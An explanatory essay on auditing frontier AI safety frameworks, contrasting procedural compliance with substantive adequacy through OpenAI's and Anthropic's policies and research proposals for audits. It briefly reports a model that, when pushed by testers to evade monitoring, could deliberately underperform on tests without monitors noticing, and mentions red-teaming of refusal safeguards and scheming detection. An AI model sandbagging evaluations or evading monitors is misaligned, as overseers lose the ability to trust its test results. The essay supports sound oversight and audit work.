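# Procedural Compliance and Substantive Adequacy in AI Safety Audits

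## What a safety framework promises and what an auditor can check

A safety framework is a document in which a developer of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) sets out how it will identify, test for and reduce severe risks from its models. These risks include help with biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, and AI systems that people can no longer control. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the research organisation METR, counts twelve companies with one by December 2025. Companies first wrote frameworks voluntarily, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with one.

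The developer writes the framework, runs the tests, interprets the results and decides whether to release the model, mostly out of public view. An outside auditor can check procedural compliance, meaning whether the developer took the steps that its framework or the law prescribes. An auditor can also judge substantive adequacy, meaning whether the tests, the reasoning, the safeguards or the framework were good enough for the risk. Compliance does not guarantee adequacy, because a developer can take every promised step and still be wrong about its model. A developer can also be right about its model despite having skipped a step.

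Someone has to choose what an audit covers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) limits one yearly outside review to procedure. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a "compliance review" of whether a company follows its framework from an "adequacy review" of whether the framework and its implementation are sufficient.

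### The parts of a framework

Most frameworks run through roughly the same sequence, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has all the parts. (The company was rewriting it in August 2026, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported, so the details below are those of version 2.)

A safety framework starts with capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which it calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI sets two, "High" and "Critical", in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, or if, with the right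 equipment, it can carry out the whole engineering process without a human. Because these thresholds are defined in words, no measurement can directly show that a model has reached one.

OpenAI uses automated tests to estimate whether a model has reached a capability threshold. For each test, it sets in advance a score, called an "indicative threshold", that signals the model may have done so. If the results are unclear, it can order slower work, such as laboratory studies or attempts by human experts to draw out dangerous behaviour. Scores depend heavily on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools and training that testers use to bring out the most a model can do. OpenAI commits to testing at the strongest settings, with a version of the model that almost never refuses and the best available scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work in steps). Even then, it treats any single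 result as a lower bound on what the model might do when others use it.

The developer then decides whether the model has reached the threshold, a step called the capability determination. At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group makes this decision from a written report of the test results. The group considers the scores but does not have to follow them. If the model has reached a threshold, the company selects safeguards, which are technical or organisational measures against misuse, theft or harmful behaviour of the model. For each safeguard, it chooses a measure of effectiveness and a level the safeguard must reach. The group then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk and makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership can approve or reject. A board committee oversees the process. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated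 Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a recent case that shows the whole sequence. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. The testers worried about contamination, meaning that the model might have already seen the answers in its training data. They built a second test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and had experts direct the model against a hardened browser and operating system. OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. It strengthened the safeguards and tested them with attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden hacking help. Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The company judged the safeguards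 sufficient, and its *Safety overview* (2026) records that it released the model two days later.

Nearly every step in that account contains both a fact an auditor could look up and a judgement an auditor could dispute. An auditor can confirm the 91.5% figure, for example, but the framework gives no number for deciding whether it is enough when combined with everything else OpenAI put in place.

### Four questions for an auditor

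An audit of procedural compliance checks whether the company took the required steps, using dates, records and signatures as evidence. The audit criterion, the standard against which the auditor compares this evidence, is the text of the framework. For instance, version 2 of OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security standards for that level. An auditor of Astra would want the date on which OpenAI specified them and the training logs from before that date. Compliance is harder to audit where the text is loose. If a company writes only that it "may" consult outside experts, it complies whether or not it consults them.

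To judge whether the capability determination was well supported, the auditor has to look at the science. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, describes several ways to do this. Assessors can rerun the developer's tests, which is most useful when a score is surprising or sits just under a threshold. They can examine whether a test measures what it is meant to measure (a hacking exercise may reward puzzle-solving more than real offensive skill). They can also trace the reasoning from the results to the conclusion, or use their own methods instead of the developer's. Each approach misses some errors. A reviewer who only reads the test design will miss a bug in the code that ran it, and rerunning a badly built test will produce the same bad result.

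Whether the safeguards work is a separate question, because a developer can be right that its model is dangerous and still protect it poorly. The direct way to find out is to attack the safeguards by trying to talk the model past its refusals or to gain access to the weights, the files that hold the trained model. Reading documentation is a weak substitute because, as the Frontier Model Forum itself points out, it describes the intended design, which limits what a reviewer can learn about performance under stress.

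An auditor can also ask whether the framework itself is sufficient. A company could do well on all the other questions while its threshold is too high or its framework omits a risk. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared five developers' frameworks with international risk-management standards and found that the frameworks often do not explain why a threshold is set where it is, or how a test result translates into the likelihood and severity of harm. The counts in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* suggest other places to look. Of the twelve company policies, eight contained conditions for halting development and only seven contained a commitment on elicitation. Because a framework cannot be the criterion for its own sufficiency, an auditor who asks this question needs a criterion from outside the company.

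### Testing a control and testing the figure

Financial auditors have long worked with a similar split. Suppose a company reports that its customers owe it $10 million. The auditor can test this figure directly by writing to the customers and asking what they owe. The auditor can also test a control, which is a specific policy, process or technical measure whose existence and working an auditor can check. For example, the company might require a second clerk to match every invoice to a delivery record before it enters the books. A control can fail in its design. If the rule let the clerk who writes the invoices also do the matching, it would not stop that clerk's fraud even when everybody followed it. A well-designed control can still fail in its operation, for example if the second clerk was away in March and nobody did the matching. Auditing standards call for some direct testing of every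 balance large enough to matter, however good the controls look.

For an AI developer, the figure is the test score, and a control might be a rule that a second team reviews the elicitation before executives see the score. An auditor can test the control's operation by confirming that the review took place, and its design by asking whether the second team had the skill and time to spot weak elicitation. Neither test checks the score itself, which would require someone to run the model.

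A procedural audit mostly tests whether the procedures in a safety framework are followed. Judging whether those procedures are well designed is substantive, even if the auditor reads only documents, because it requires a view about what would work.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a framework requires a developer to run a hacking test before release and to add stronger safeguards if the model scores 50% or more. The developer runs the 100-task test three weeks before release, and the model solves 40 tasks. An executive signs a statement that the model is below the threshold, and the developer releases it with ordinary safeguards.

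The elicitation was weak, though. The developer tested the ordinary version of the model, which refused 12 tasks and ran out of steps on another 10. A version that does not refuse, given more steps, would have solved those 22 as well, raising the score to 62%.

A procedural auditor asks for the test log, the score sheet and the signed determination, and finds all of them. The test came before the release and the score of 40 was below the threshold of 50, so the framework required nothing further. The auditor accurately reports that the developer complied.

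An auditor of the determination reads the transcripts, notices the refusals, reruns the test properly and gets 62%. They report that the determination is wrong and that, under the framework's rule, the model needs stronger safeguards. An auditor of the safeguards attacks the ones in place and may well find that they work as intended, but if this auditor accepts the 40% result without checking it, the attacks will be too weak for the model actually deployed. An auditor of the framework asks why the threshold is 50% and, more importantly, why the framework has no rule about elicitation.

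Such a rule would change the procedural result too. If the framework told the developer to test a version that does not refuse, the procedural auditor could catch that error from the log alone, with no expertise in hacking. An instruction only to elicit "properly" would require the auditor to judge whether the developer had done so. Where procedural audit ends and substantive audit begins therefore depends on how the framework is worded. Many real frameworks contain fewer specific requirements for a procedural auditor to check than this one does. Anthropic, for example, states that it cannot yet specify in much detail in advance which tests will decide whether a model has passed a threshold.

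In the reverse case, a second developer under the same framework releases its model first and runs the test two weeks later. The elicitation is good, the score is 35%, and the developer correctly concludes that the model is below the threshold. The procedural auditor reports a breach, while the auditor of the determination reports that the conclusion is sound. The breach still matters, because for two weeks the developer did not know whether the model it had released needed stronger safeguards, and it was lucky that the model did not.

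| | Determination right | Determination wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Test on time** | Procedural audit: pass. Substantive audit: pass. | Procedural audit: pass. Substantive audit: fail. (Recorded 40%, really 62%) |
| **Test late** | Procedural audit: fail. Substantive audit: pass. (35%, two weeks after release) | Procedural audit: fail. Substantive audit: fail. |

A reader needs the substantive result to tell the two cases in the top row apart and the procedural result to tell the timely test from the late one.

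The table simplifies by assuming that somebody knows the right answer. An auditor who gets 62% has shown that the developer's determination was wrong, but one who reruns the second developer's test and also gets 35% has shown only that two teams failed to get a higher score from the model. A financial auditor can ask a customer to confirm a debt, but there is no comparable way to confirm the upper limit of what a model can do. The model may also underperform on purpose. When testers at OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in tests without the monitors noticing. A substantive "pass" is therefore usually a weaker finding than a substantive "fail".

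### The case for each kind of audit

The case for a procedural audit is mostly practical. The framework's text provides clear criteria, and two auditors with the same records should reach the same finding. Firms with long experience of compliance work already exist, whereas the Frontier Model Forum says that few organisations can assess frontier models rigorously and that there are no technical standards for the tests.

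The case for a substantive audit starts from the framework's purpose, which is to prevent severe harm. Whether harm occurs depends on what the model can do and whether the safeguards hold. A developer can have its paperwork in order and still be wrong about both. In the invented example, only an auditor allowed to question the 40% figure would have found the 62% figure.

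## Anthropic's annual review, limited to procedure

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company to commissioning an outside review, about once a year, of whether it kept to the policy's "main procedural commitments". The review will "focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The policy gives no reason for that limit. It also does not specify who should do the review, which commitments count as the main ones, or whether anyone outside the company will see the result.

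The first version of the policy already had procedural commitments, such as appointing a Responsible Scaling Officer, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance. The annual outside review dates from version 2.0, in October 2024. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic said it expected to revise the list of commitments, because nobody had done such a review before, and promised more frequent internal reviews. By version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, Anthropic had removed the remark about revising the list and made internal review a separate item, but the sentence about procedure was unchanged. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, still linked to version 3.4 in mid-November.

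The rest of the policy changed much more. Among other things, Version 2.2 required Anthropic to run a full assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute" (a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms) or after six months of other improvements, to test versions of the model without safety training, and to re-approve its safeguards every year. Version 3.0, in February 2026, shifted the emphasis to Risk Reports, periodic documents in which Anthropic assesses the risks of its models and explains why it is going ahead. For future models, the policy now calls for a strong argument that the risk is low, whereas earlier versions listed the controls a developer should have.

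In the post announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) explained that capability levels set in advance had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. That is a fair reason to rewrite a policy. The rewritten policy, to which the annual review now applies, contains more about writing and approving documents and less about testing models.

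### What a procedural reviewer could check

Version 3.4 still contains many deadlines and approvals. The table lists some of them beside judgements on the same subject that a procedural review would not assess.

| Subject | What a reviewer could check | What the review would leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Reports | Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, covering its models as of a date no more than 30 days earlier | Whether the risk assessment is adequate |
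| Riskier internal models | Anthropic publishes an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model poses significantly more risk | Whether the model does pose more risk |
| Redactions | Anthropic discloses each one, and shares the full report with at least 200 employees | Whether the public version still lets a reader judge the conclusions |
| Arguments that other companies' models are just as risky | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust approve the report if such an argument plays a major role | Whether the argument is any good |
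| Reports of noncompliance | Staff have more than one person to report to, and the board gets quarterly updates | Whether a breach creates a material safety risk |
| Changes to the policy | The board approves them, and Anthropic publishes them by the day they take effect | Whether the new policy is sufficient |

Besides having the final word on the risk assessment, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide what to develop or release as a result. The officer also oversees the policy's implementation, receives reports of noncompliance and makes the judgement calls on what the policy means. This last power is awkward for an auditor. If a rule is ambiguous, the reviewer has to compare the company's conduct with a text that one of the company's own officers interprets. (Staff do have another route: they can report a breach to an executive who does not answer to the officer,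 and a board member receives any report about the officer's own conduct.)

In February 2026, shortly before version 3.0, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. In its online log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway, as a precaution. A procedural reviewer could have confirmed that Anthropic wrote the required capability report and that the two executives made the decision, but would not have assessed whether Opus 4.6 could do the researcher's work.

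### The lapses of October 2024

The best available evidence of what a procedural review might find is Anthropic's review of itself. When the company introduced version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it listed four instances in which it had fallen short of "the full letter" of the first version.

The simplest lapse was purely procedural. The policy called for tests every three months, and the latest round finished three days late. Anyone with the two dates could see this. Anthropic says its teams used the delay to refine their elicitation, which made the tests better. That is plausible, and a model is unlikely to become dangerous in three days. But a reviewer confined to procedure could not judge this defence, because it concerns the quality of the tests.

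Anthropic had also replaced the tasks that the policy named for testing autonomy, meaning how well a model works by itself, without updating the policy. It thought the policy was unclear about whether an update was required, and considered the new tasks a stronger test. The missing update was a procedural issue. It matters more whether the new tasks were in fact stronger, which is a substantive question, because a developer with the same freedom could replace a hard test with an easy one.

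Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques. Anthropic mentions chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and best-of-N, in which the model makes several attempts and the tester keeps the best. The omission was partly a procedural lapse, since a reviewer could spot it in the test logs, but its effect on the scores is substantive and can be large. If a model solves a task on 20% of its attempts, a tester who allows one attempt will usually record a failure, while an attacker who makes ten independent attempts and can tell which ones worked will succeed 89% of the time.

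The remaining lapse concerned a safety margin. The first version of the policy called for a buffer of sixfold scaling between the model under test and the dangerous level of capability, but in one domain Anthropic had not designed its tests to establish that buffer. It relied on observation and rough predictions because its techniques could not produce confident ones. The margin is important because models keep improving between tests. If a developer tests after every fourfold increase in scale, a proven sixfold margin means that the model cannot cross the threshold unnoticed between tests. A procedural reviewer would have been right to record a breach, but the underlying problem was scientific, because Anthropic had promised a measurement that it did not know how to make.

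The missing elicitation probably mattered most for risk, because it could have made Anthropic's conclusion about a model wrong on the day it was reached. The unproven margin affected how long a correct conclusion would stay correct. The three days hardly mattered. Anthropic considers the risk from all four lapses minimal. It thought substantial under-elicitation was unlikely and that capabilities were improving smoothly enough with scale for rough predictions to do for the time being. It may well have been right about the models of 2024, but these are the company's own estimates of how reliable its tests are, and the annual review would not examine them. A procedural reviewer could list the four breaches but would have no basis for ranking them by danger.

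Anthropic concluded that its rules needed more flexibility and that it needed to track compliance better. Version 2.0 extended the testing interval from three months to six, clarified the ambiguous wording and replaced the sixfold buffer with informal forecasts. It also dropped a rule that tied elicitation to 1% of computing power. There was a case for these changes, since Anthropic had found that the three-month cycle pushed its teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly. But looser rules also leave a procedural reviewer with fewer violations to find. Under the new interval, the late tests of 2024 would have been on time without the model being any less dangerous.

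A more recent lapse better shows the value of checking procedure. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report disclosed that its biological-weapons classifiers, the automated filters that block dangerous requests and answers, had been off for contractors' conversations with its models. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, put the gap at eleven months. A reviewer could have caught this early by checking whether the filters were running on every channel, without knowing any biology or judging how good the filters were.

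It is less clear that the annual review would cover such a check. In version 3.4, Anthropic plans to maintain these classifiers, but the policy also lets it depart from the safeguards described in a Risk Report if it tracks and reports noteworthy deviations. On that reading, Anthropic complied with the policy by reporting the deviation.

Anthropic itself disclosed the lapses to the public in both 2024 and 2026. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi praised the August report for alarming disclosures that the company did not have to make, but added that this presumes "they are not silently omitting the worst of it". An outside procedural review would be one way to test that presumption.

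### Whether the annual review has happened

A yearly review adopted in October 2024 would have been due around October 2025 and again around October 2026. Anthropic's log of policy changes covers each version, the 2024 lapses and a revised process for staff to report breaches. Up to its May 2026 entry, the log has no record of a completed outside review of procedure and no reviewer's name. In November, Zinner noted that the latest dated entry on the policy page was the August Risk Report.

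Anthropic may have commissioned a review and kept it private, which the policy permits. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether the company has met this commitment, even though a dated engagement letter would make it easy to verify.

### A separate review of the risk assessment

The external review of Risk Reports, which Anthropic introduced with version 3.0, comes much closer to an adequacy review. Under the current rules, an outside organisation receives a private copy of the report, from which Anthropic may remove only what it must to obey the law or protect its legal rights. The reviewer then writes a public commentary on four topics:

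- whether the report contains enough information to assess the risks
- how strong its reasoning and analysis are
- whether the reviewer disagrees with any key claim, and why
- what Anthropic could do to reduce the risks further

The reviewer also judges the redactions in the public version, including whether they hide anything that bears on a disagreement.

Anthropic has fairly strict rules about who can conduct this review. Reviewers need expertise in testing for dangerous capabilities, including the ways such tests can mislead. They cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and their revenue should not depend entirely on continued work from Anthropic and similar companies. They can publish what they like, including complaints about how the company behaved during the review, as long as they protect confidential information. The policy has no comparable rules for the annual procedural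 reviewer.

The external reviewer comments on a document that Anthropic wrote, and the policy gives the reviewer no right to rerun tests. The comments may also come too late to affect a decision. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer will normally have approved the report before reviewers receive it. Anthropic sends it to reviewers within a week of sending it to the board, then asks for comments within 30 days. The company says it will try to move towards finishing the external review before the board's review.

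In April 2026, version 3.2 shifted some control from management to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic briefs on risks and consults about changes to the policy. Under this version, the Trust can request an external review of all or part of a Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewer.

### When that review becomes compulsory

Unless the Trust asks for one, Anthropic has to complete a full external review only when a Risk Report meets two conditions. The report must cover a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automated AI research. It must also be "significantly redacted", meaning that Anthropic has cut so much from the public version that outside readers cannot properly judge its conclusions for themselves. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust can each decide that a report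 is significantly redacted.

The threshold for automated research can be met in two ways. Anthropic's models could become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or the pace of AI progress could double, plausibly because AI was doing much of the research. Anthropic revised this definition in April 2026 and again in July, saying that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". So the company both defines the threshold that makes its own review compulsory and decides when that threshold has been met.

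Zinner reported that in a November 10 filing for its share offering, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold on the basis of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A document dated the day before had placed its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, below the threshold, though with some uncertainty. These statements are compatible, but they fit badly with the rule on external review, which refers to a *model* that crosses the threshold, because Anthropic has not named a model that has done so.

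Another part of the policy suggests that a review should now follow anyway. Anthropic's plan for this threshold includes Risk Reports subject to review by at least one disinterested outside party, and it does not mention redactions. However, a footnote describes the plan as a summary of commitments made elsewhere in the policy, so the two conditions may still apply. The Responsible Scaling Officer would have to settle the question.

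None of this made a review of the August report compulsory, because Anthropic had not yet concluded that it had met the threshold. METR reviewed parts of the report anyway, as it had reviewed one section of the February report (METR, 2026). *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the argument that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against its wishes. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026) found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold in July. Even if they had, a review would not have been compulsory, because the requirement depends on Anthropic's own conclusion.

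These two reviews also fell short of the compulsory version. A full review must cover every section of a report, though different reviewers can divide the work. For the misalignment section, Anthropic also kept the right to veto publication or redact the text, which its rules for compulsory reviews don't mention. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions during the publication review.

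Anthropic has since offered outsiders access to the company as well as a report to read. Nolan (2026) reported the arrangement in September 2026 in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had begun working with embedded evaluators, who are meant to have access like an employee's. These evaluators might examine the tests themselves, which neither the annual review nor the external review guarantees. Version 3.4 does not require the arrangement, so annual reviewers checking compliance with that version would have no reason to ask whether it continues. Amodei wants legislation to cover both auditing and embedded evaluators.

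## Two research proposals: test adherence, or test the safety claims themselves

Anthropic has promised a yearly review of procedure but has not explained how a reviewer should carry it out. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had promised one too by the time Homewood and colleagues worked out methods for such reviews in 2025. Homewood and colleagues left the question of adequacy to a separate paper. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed a broader audit, in which the auditor also checks whether a company's claims about the safety of its models are true.

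The two proposals come from overlapping groups of researchers. Aidan Homewood and Miles Brundage are co-authors of each other's papers, and Noemi Dreksler, Malcolm Murray and Michael Chen worked on both. The proposals differ mainly in the audit criterion, which affects who chooses the tests and what skills the auditor needs.

### Three ways to test adherence

To check whether a company follows its framework, reviewers first have to turn the text into something they can test. Grading each commitment as written takes the least work. If a framework promises to "solicit internal and external feedback on the capabilities report", the reviewer looks for the feedback and records a pass, a fail, or an intermediate grade such as "partially compliant". Outsiders can easily follow the results because each grade corresponds to a sentence in the framework. But the grade also depends on how the reviewer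 interprets that sentence. A single supportive email from a professor might satisfy one reviewer but not another who wants written comments from several specialists.

A company can reduce this ambiguity by translating its commitments into controls before the review. It starts with an objective, an outcome that must hold for the company to keep its commitment. It then lists the controls that support the objective, adding new ones where necessary. The reviewer tests a random selection of controls for each objective and reports any that are missing or broken. Auditors in finance and technology already work this way. Staff find a concrete control easier to follow than a vague promise, and a reviewer who finds a failure can point to what needs fixing. But a full set of controls is expensive to write, and an overly rigid set may slow the company's response to a new risk that no control covers.

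The remaining method is to rate the maturity of each process on a five-level scale. Homewood and colleagues illustrate it with a commitment to forecast when models will reach capability thresholds. At level 1, the company does little or no forecasting. At level 2, it has a documented process and repeats it, perhaps every quarter. At level 3, it carries out the whole process consistently and uses the forecasts to decide how to prepare. At level 4, it also tracks how accurate its forecasters have been. At level 5, its forecasters consistently match the best in the world, and the reviewer can confirm this by recalculating their scores. The company sets a target level for each process and complies if it reaches that level.

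The usual target on a maturity scale is level 3. A company at that level could forecast diligently, act on every forecast and be wrong each time, because accuracy is required only at level 5. The scale can therefore measure substance only if the company aims unusually high. Homewood and colleagues think the method probably still goes beyond a compliance review, because a company has to define several levels, while compliance needs only one. They suggest direct grading if a company wants to keep costs down, and controls if it wants more specific findings.

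### Five passed controls and a wrong safety case

A safety case is a document that sets out, claim by claim and with evidence for each, why a system is safe enough to use. Homewood and colleagues illustrate a control framework with a hypothetical objective, keeping a safety case accurate after a model's release. They give it five controls, and the reviewer marks each one "yes" or "no".

A company could pass all five with a wrong safety case. Suppose a developer releases a model in early January. Its safety case claims that the model cannot guide a novice through an attack on a corporate network, because the model failed nearly all of the developer's hacking tests. In February, an outside programmer publishes a free scaffold. With this scaffold, the model passes most of the same tests, so the claim is already false when the reviewer arrives in late March.

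| Control | What the reviewer finds | Why the error survives |
|---|---|---|
| Two team members are designated safety-case monitors | Both names are on the staff list | Neither has tried the model with the new scaffold |
| The on-call engineer has a protocol for escalating incidents | The protocol exists, and the engineers know it | Nobody has detected an attack, so there has been nothing to escalate |
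| Product managers have a system for sorting user feedback | The system works, and managers use it daily | People who use the model for attacks do not complain that it works |
| The company reviews its threat model every quarter | The minutes bear a date in January | The review took place before the scaffold appeared |
| The team holds a check-in meeting on the safety case after each release | The minutes bear a date in January | The company has not released anything since |

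The reviewer correctly marks "yes" five times. The controls have some value, since a worried user or a detected attack would trigger several of them. But none of them requires anyone to retest the model.

The safety case could also have been wrong from the start, for example because the developer's elicitation was weak. The objective is to *keep* the safety case accurate, which presupposes that it was accurate on release.

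Better controls would help, and Homewood and colleagues offered theirs only to illustrate the format. The developer could require its staff to rerun the hacking tests every month with the best public scaffolds, and to withdraw the safety case if the model passes more than a set number of them. A reviewer who knew nothing about hacking could then check each month's log to see whether the staff had skipped the tests or ignored the results. But someone would first have to realise that public scaffolds matter, then choose the tests and the number. Those are judgements about adequacy, and a compliance reviewer who receives a finished list of controls has no mandate to revisit them.

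### Commitments too vague to break

Homewood and colleagues warn that compliance reviews could become "mere box-ticking exercises" if the commitments are so vague that almost any behaviour satisfies them. They cite, for example, OpenAI, which called the risk thresholds in its first framework, from 2023, "speculative", and Google DeepMind, which expected its security measures "to evolve substantially". A reviewer can hardly show that a company has broken such a commitment. They can spend time trying to work out what the company meant, or report that they cannot determine compliance.

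The suggested remedy is for companies to state more specifically what will trigger an action. Google DeepMind, for instance, could name the sources of security advice it expects to rely on and make someone responsible for acting on them. Reviewers could also list every commitment that needs more precise wording. Even an inconclusive review would then be useful if the company acted on the list.

Companies' safety frameworks are often vague. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve of them in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions such as pausing development, and all twelve scored below 25% on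 defining how much risk they would accept. Stelling and colleagues concluded that outsiders would struggle to determine whether companies had kept their commitments. At least one company, Anthropic, has since rewritten its framework.

Vague commitments weaken a compliance review more than they weaken a broader audit, because the compliance reviewer has no other criterion to apply. Other things being equal, the company with the loosest framework is the most likely to pass.

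### Testing the claims

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors verify a company's safety claims and compare its systems and practices with its own policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice. Where these offer too little guidance, auditors could use criteria that experts have developed for the specific risk. They would choose their own measures, decide how to draw out a model's abilities and what counts as success, and could widen the audit if they found something worrying. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have this freedom because a narrow scope can let a company meet its commitments "in form but not in substance".

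In the invented example, such an auditor would start from the claim that the model cannot guide a novice through an attack. They would test the claim with the best available tools, including the scaffold from February, and find it false. They would still check whether the quarterly review took place, because the company's policy is one of their criteria. The broader audit therefore includes a compliance review. It also lets an auditor criticise a company that followed a weak rule, as long as the auditor can point to better practice elsewhere.

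An accurate finding about one model can be misleading about the company, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. Auditors might test the public version of a model while the company uses a riskier version internally, or test a configuration that the company changes a week later. Anthropic's unfiltered conversations between contractors and its models are an example, because an auditor who attacked only the public product would probably have found the bioweapon classifiers running. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its unreleased models, computing hardware and decision-making.

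They also distinguish four levels of assurance, meaning how much confidence an audit justifies:

- **Level 1** takes a few weeks to a few months and costs very roughly $300,000 to $600,000. Auditors test one system and mostly take the company's statements on trust. They might report finding no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks, but they could miss abilities that only sophisticated elicitation brings out.
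- **Level 2** takes months and might cost $1 million or more. Auditors interview staff, read internal documents and rerun some of the company's tests. They might report that they reproduced the company's results and that it followed its release procedure, which is a substantive finding and a procedural one in the same sentence.
- **Levels 3 and 4** involve continuous access and could cost several million dollars a year. At level 3, auditors should catch most concealment, such as an undisclosed major training run. At level 4, they should catch deception even by a determined and well-funded company. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible.

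An audit with a broad scope can therefore be shallow. A compliance reviewer who spends months with the logs and the staff might learn more about a company's real practices than a level 1 auditor who tests one model for three weeks. Anyone relying on an audit report needs to know both what the auditor was allowed to question and how thoroughly the auditor investigated.

### Confirming a result or testing it another way

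An auditor can test a claim by examining the developer's evidence or by collecting new evidence. The Frontier Model Forum calls the first approach "confirmation". It includes rerunning the developer's tests, examining their design and tracing the developer's reasoning, as METR did with Anthropic's evidence on automated research. In a "robustness" assessment, outsiders apply their own methods, such as METR's tasks for testing how well models do AI research by themselves and Apollo Research's techniques for detecting scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developer did not intend.

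Both kinds of assessment go further than a compliance review. In the case of the developer whose model solved 40 of 100 hacking tasks, an auditor who reruns those tasks is doing confirmation. An auditor who tests robustness might instead set the model to work on a realistic copy of a corporate network. If the model fails there too, the developer's conclusion is better supported, because two different methods are less likely to share the same flaw. If it succeeds, the developer needs to explain why the results differ.

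The two approaches require different kinds of access. To replicate a test, an assessor may need a nearly identical model and the exact prompts and scoring rules, which a developer may be unable to share without revealing company secrets. Even with this access, results may differ because a model does not give the same answers every time. An assessor using independent methods may need only a representative version of the model and the existing documentation, though a version with less safety training can help. The results then depend heavily on the assessor's skill, since a mediocre hacker's failure to make an attack work is weak evidence that the model is safe.

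The Frontier Model Forum suggests that targeted confirmation may be enough for models far from a critical threshold, while models near or above one might benefit from both approaches. This would save scarce effort, but the main evidence of a model's distance from the threshold usually comes from the developer's own tests. If those tests used weak elicitation, a dangerous model would look like one that needs little outside scrutiny. The Forum represents the developers, who would bear much of the cost of extra testing.

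### Who has the skills

The most practical objection to a broad audit is that hardly anyone can carry it out. The table shows how Homewood and colleagues rated six kinds of potential reviewer on knowledge of frontier AI, experience of compliance reviews and ability to handle sensitive information.

| Reviewer | Frontier AI | Compliance reviews | Sensitive information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG, PwC) | Low | High | High |
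| AI evaluation firms (such as METR, Apollo Research) | High | Low | Medium |
| Consulting firms | Low | Low | High |
| AI audit firms | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Security audit firms | Low | Medium | High |
| Law firms | Low | Medium | Medium |

Nobody scores "high" on both AI and compliance. The AI audit firms in the middle mostly check products that other companies build on top of frontier models. This could be a reason to keep audits narrow for now. If auditors cannot tell a good capability test from a bad one, their opinion of a test is worth little, and a favourable opinion could make a dangerous model look safe. Brundage and colleagues share some of this concern, warning that demanding more than the available auditors can deliver would encourage corner-cutting.

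But the ratings support joint teams at least as well, because the accounting firms are strong where the evaluation firms are weak. Homewood and colleagues reach the same conclusion, even though their proposal covers only compliance. They recommend a Big Four firm alone for the cheapest kind of review, but add an evaluation firm for a more ambitious one and specialists from several fields for a comprehensive one.

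Joint teams also have drawbacks. The company has more contracts to negotiate, and the firms can blame each other when something goes wrong. Brundage and colleagues propose a lead auditor who hires the specialists and takes responsibility for the whole audit. That settles who is responsible for a mistake, but an accountant leading the audit would still have little ability to check a biologist's conclusions. A lead auditor from an evaluation firm would have similar trouble checking the compliance work, although that seems easier to learn.

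### How much expertise a procedural check needs

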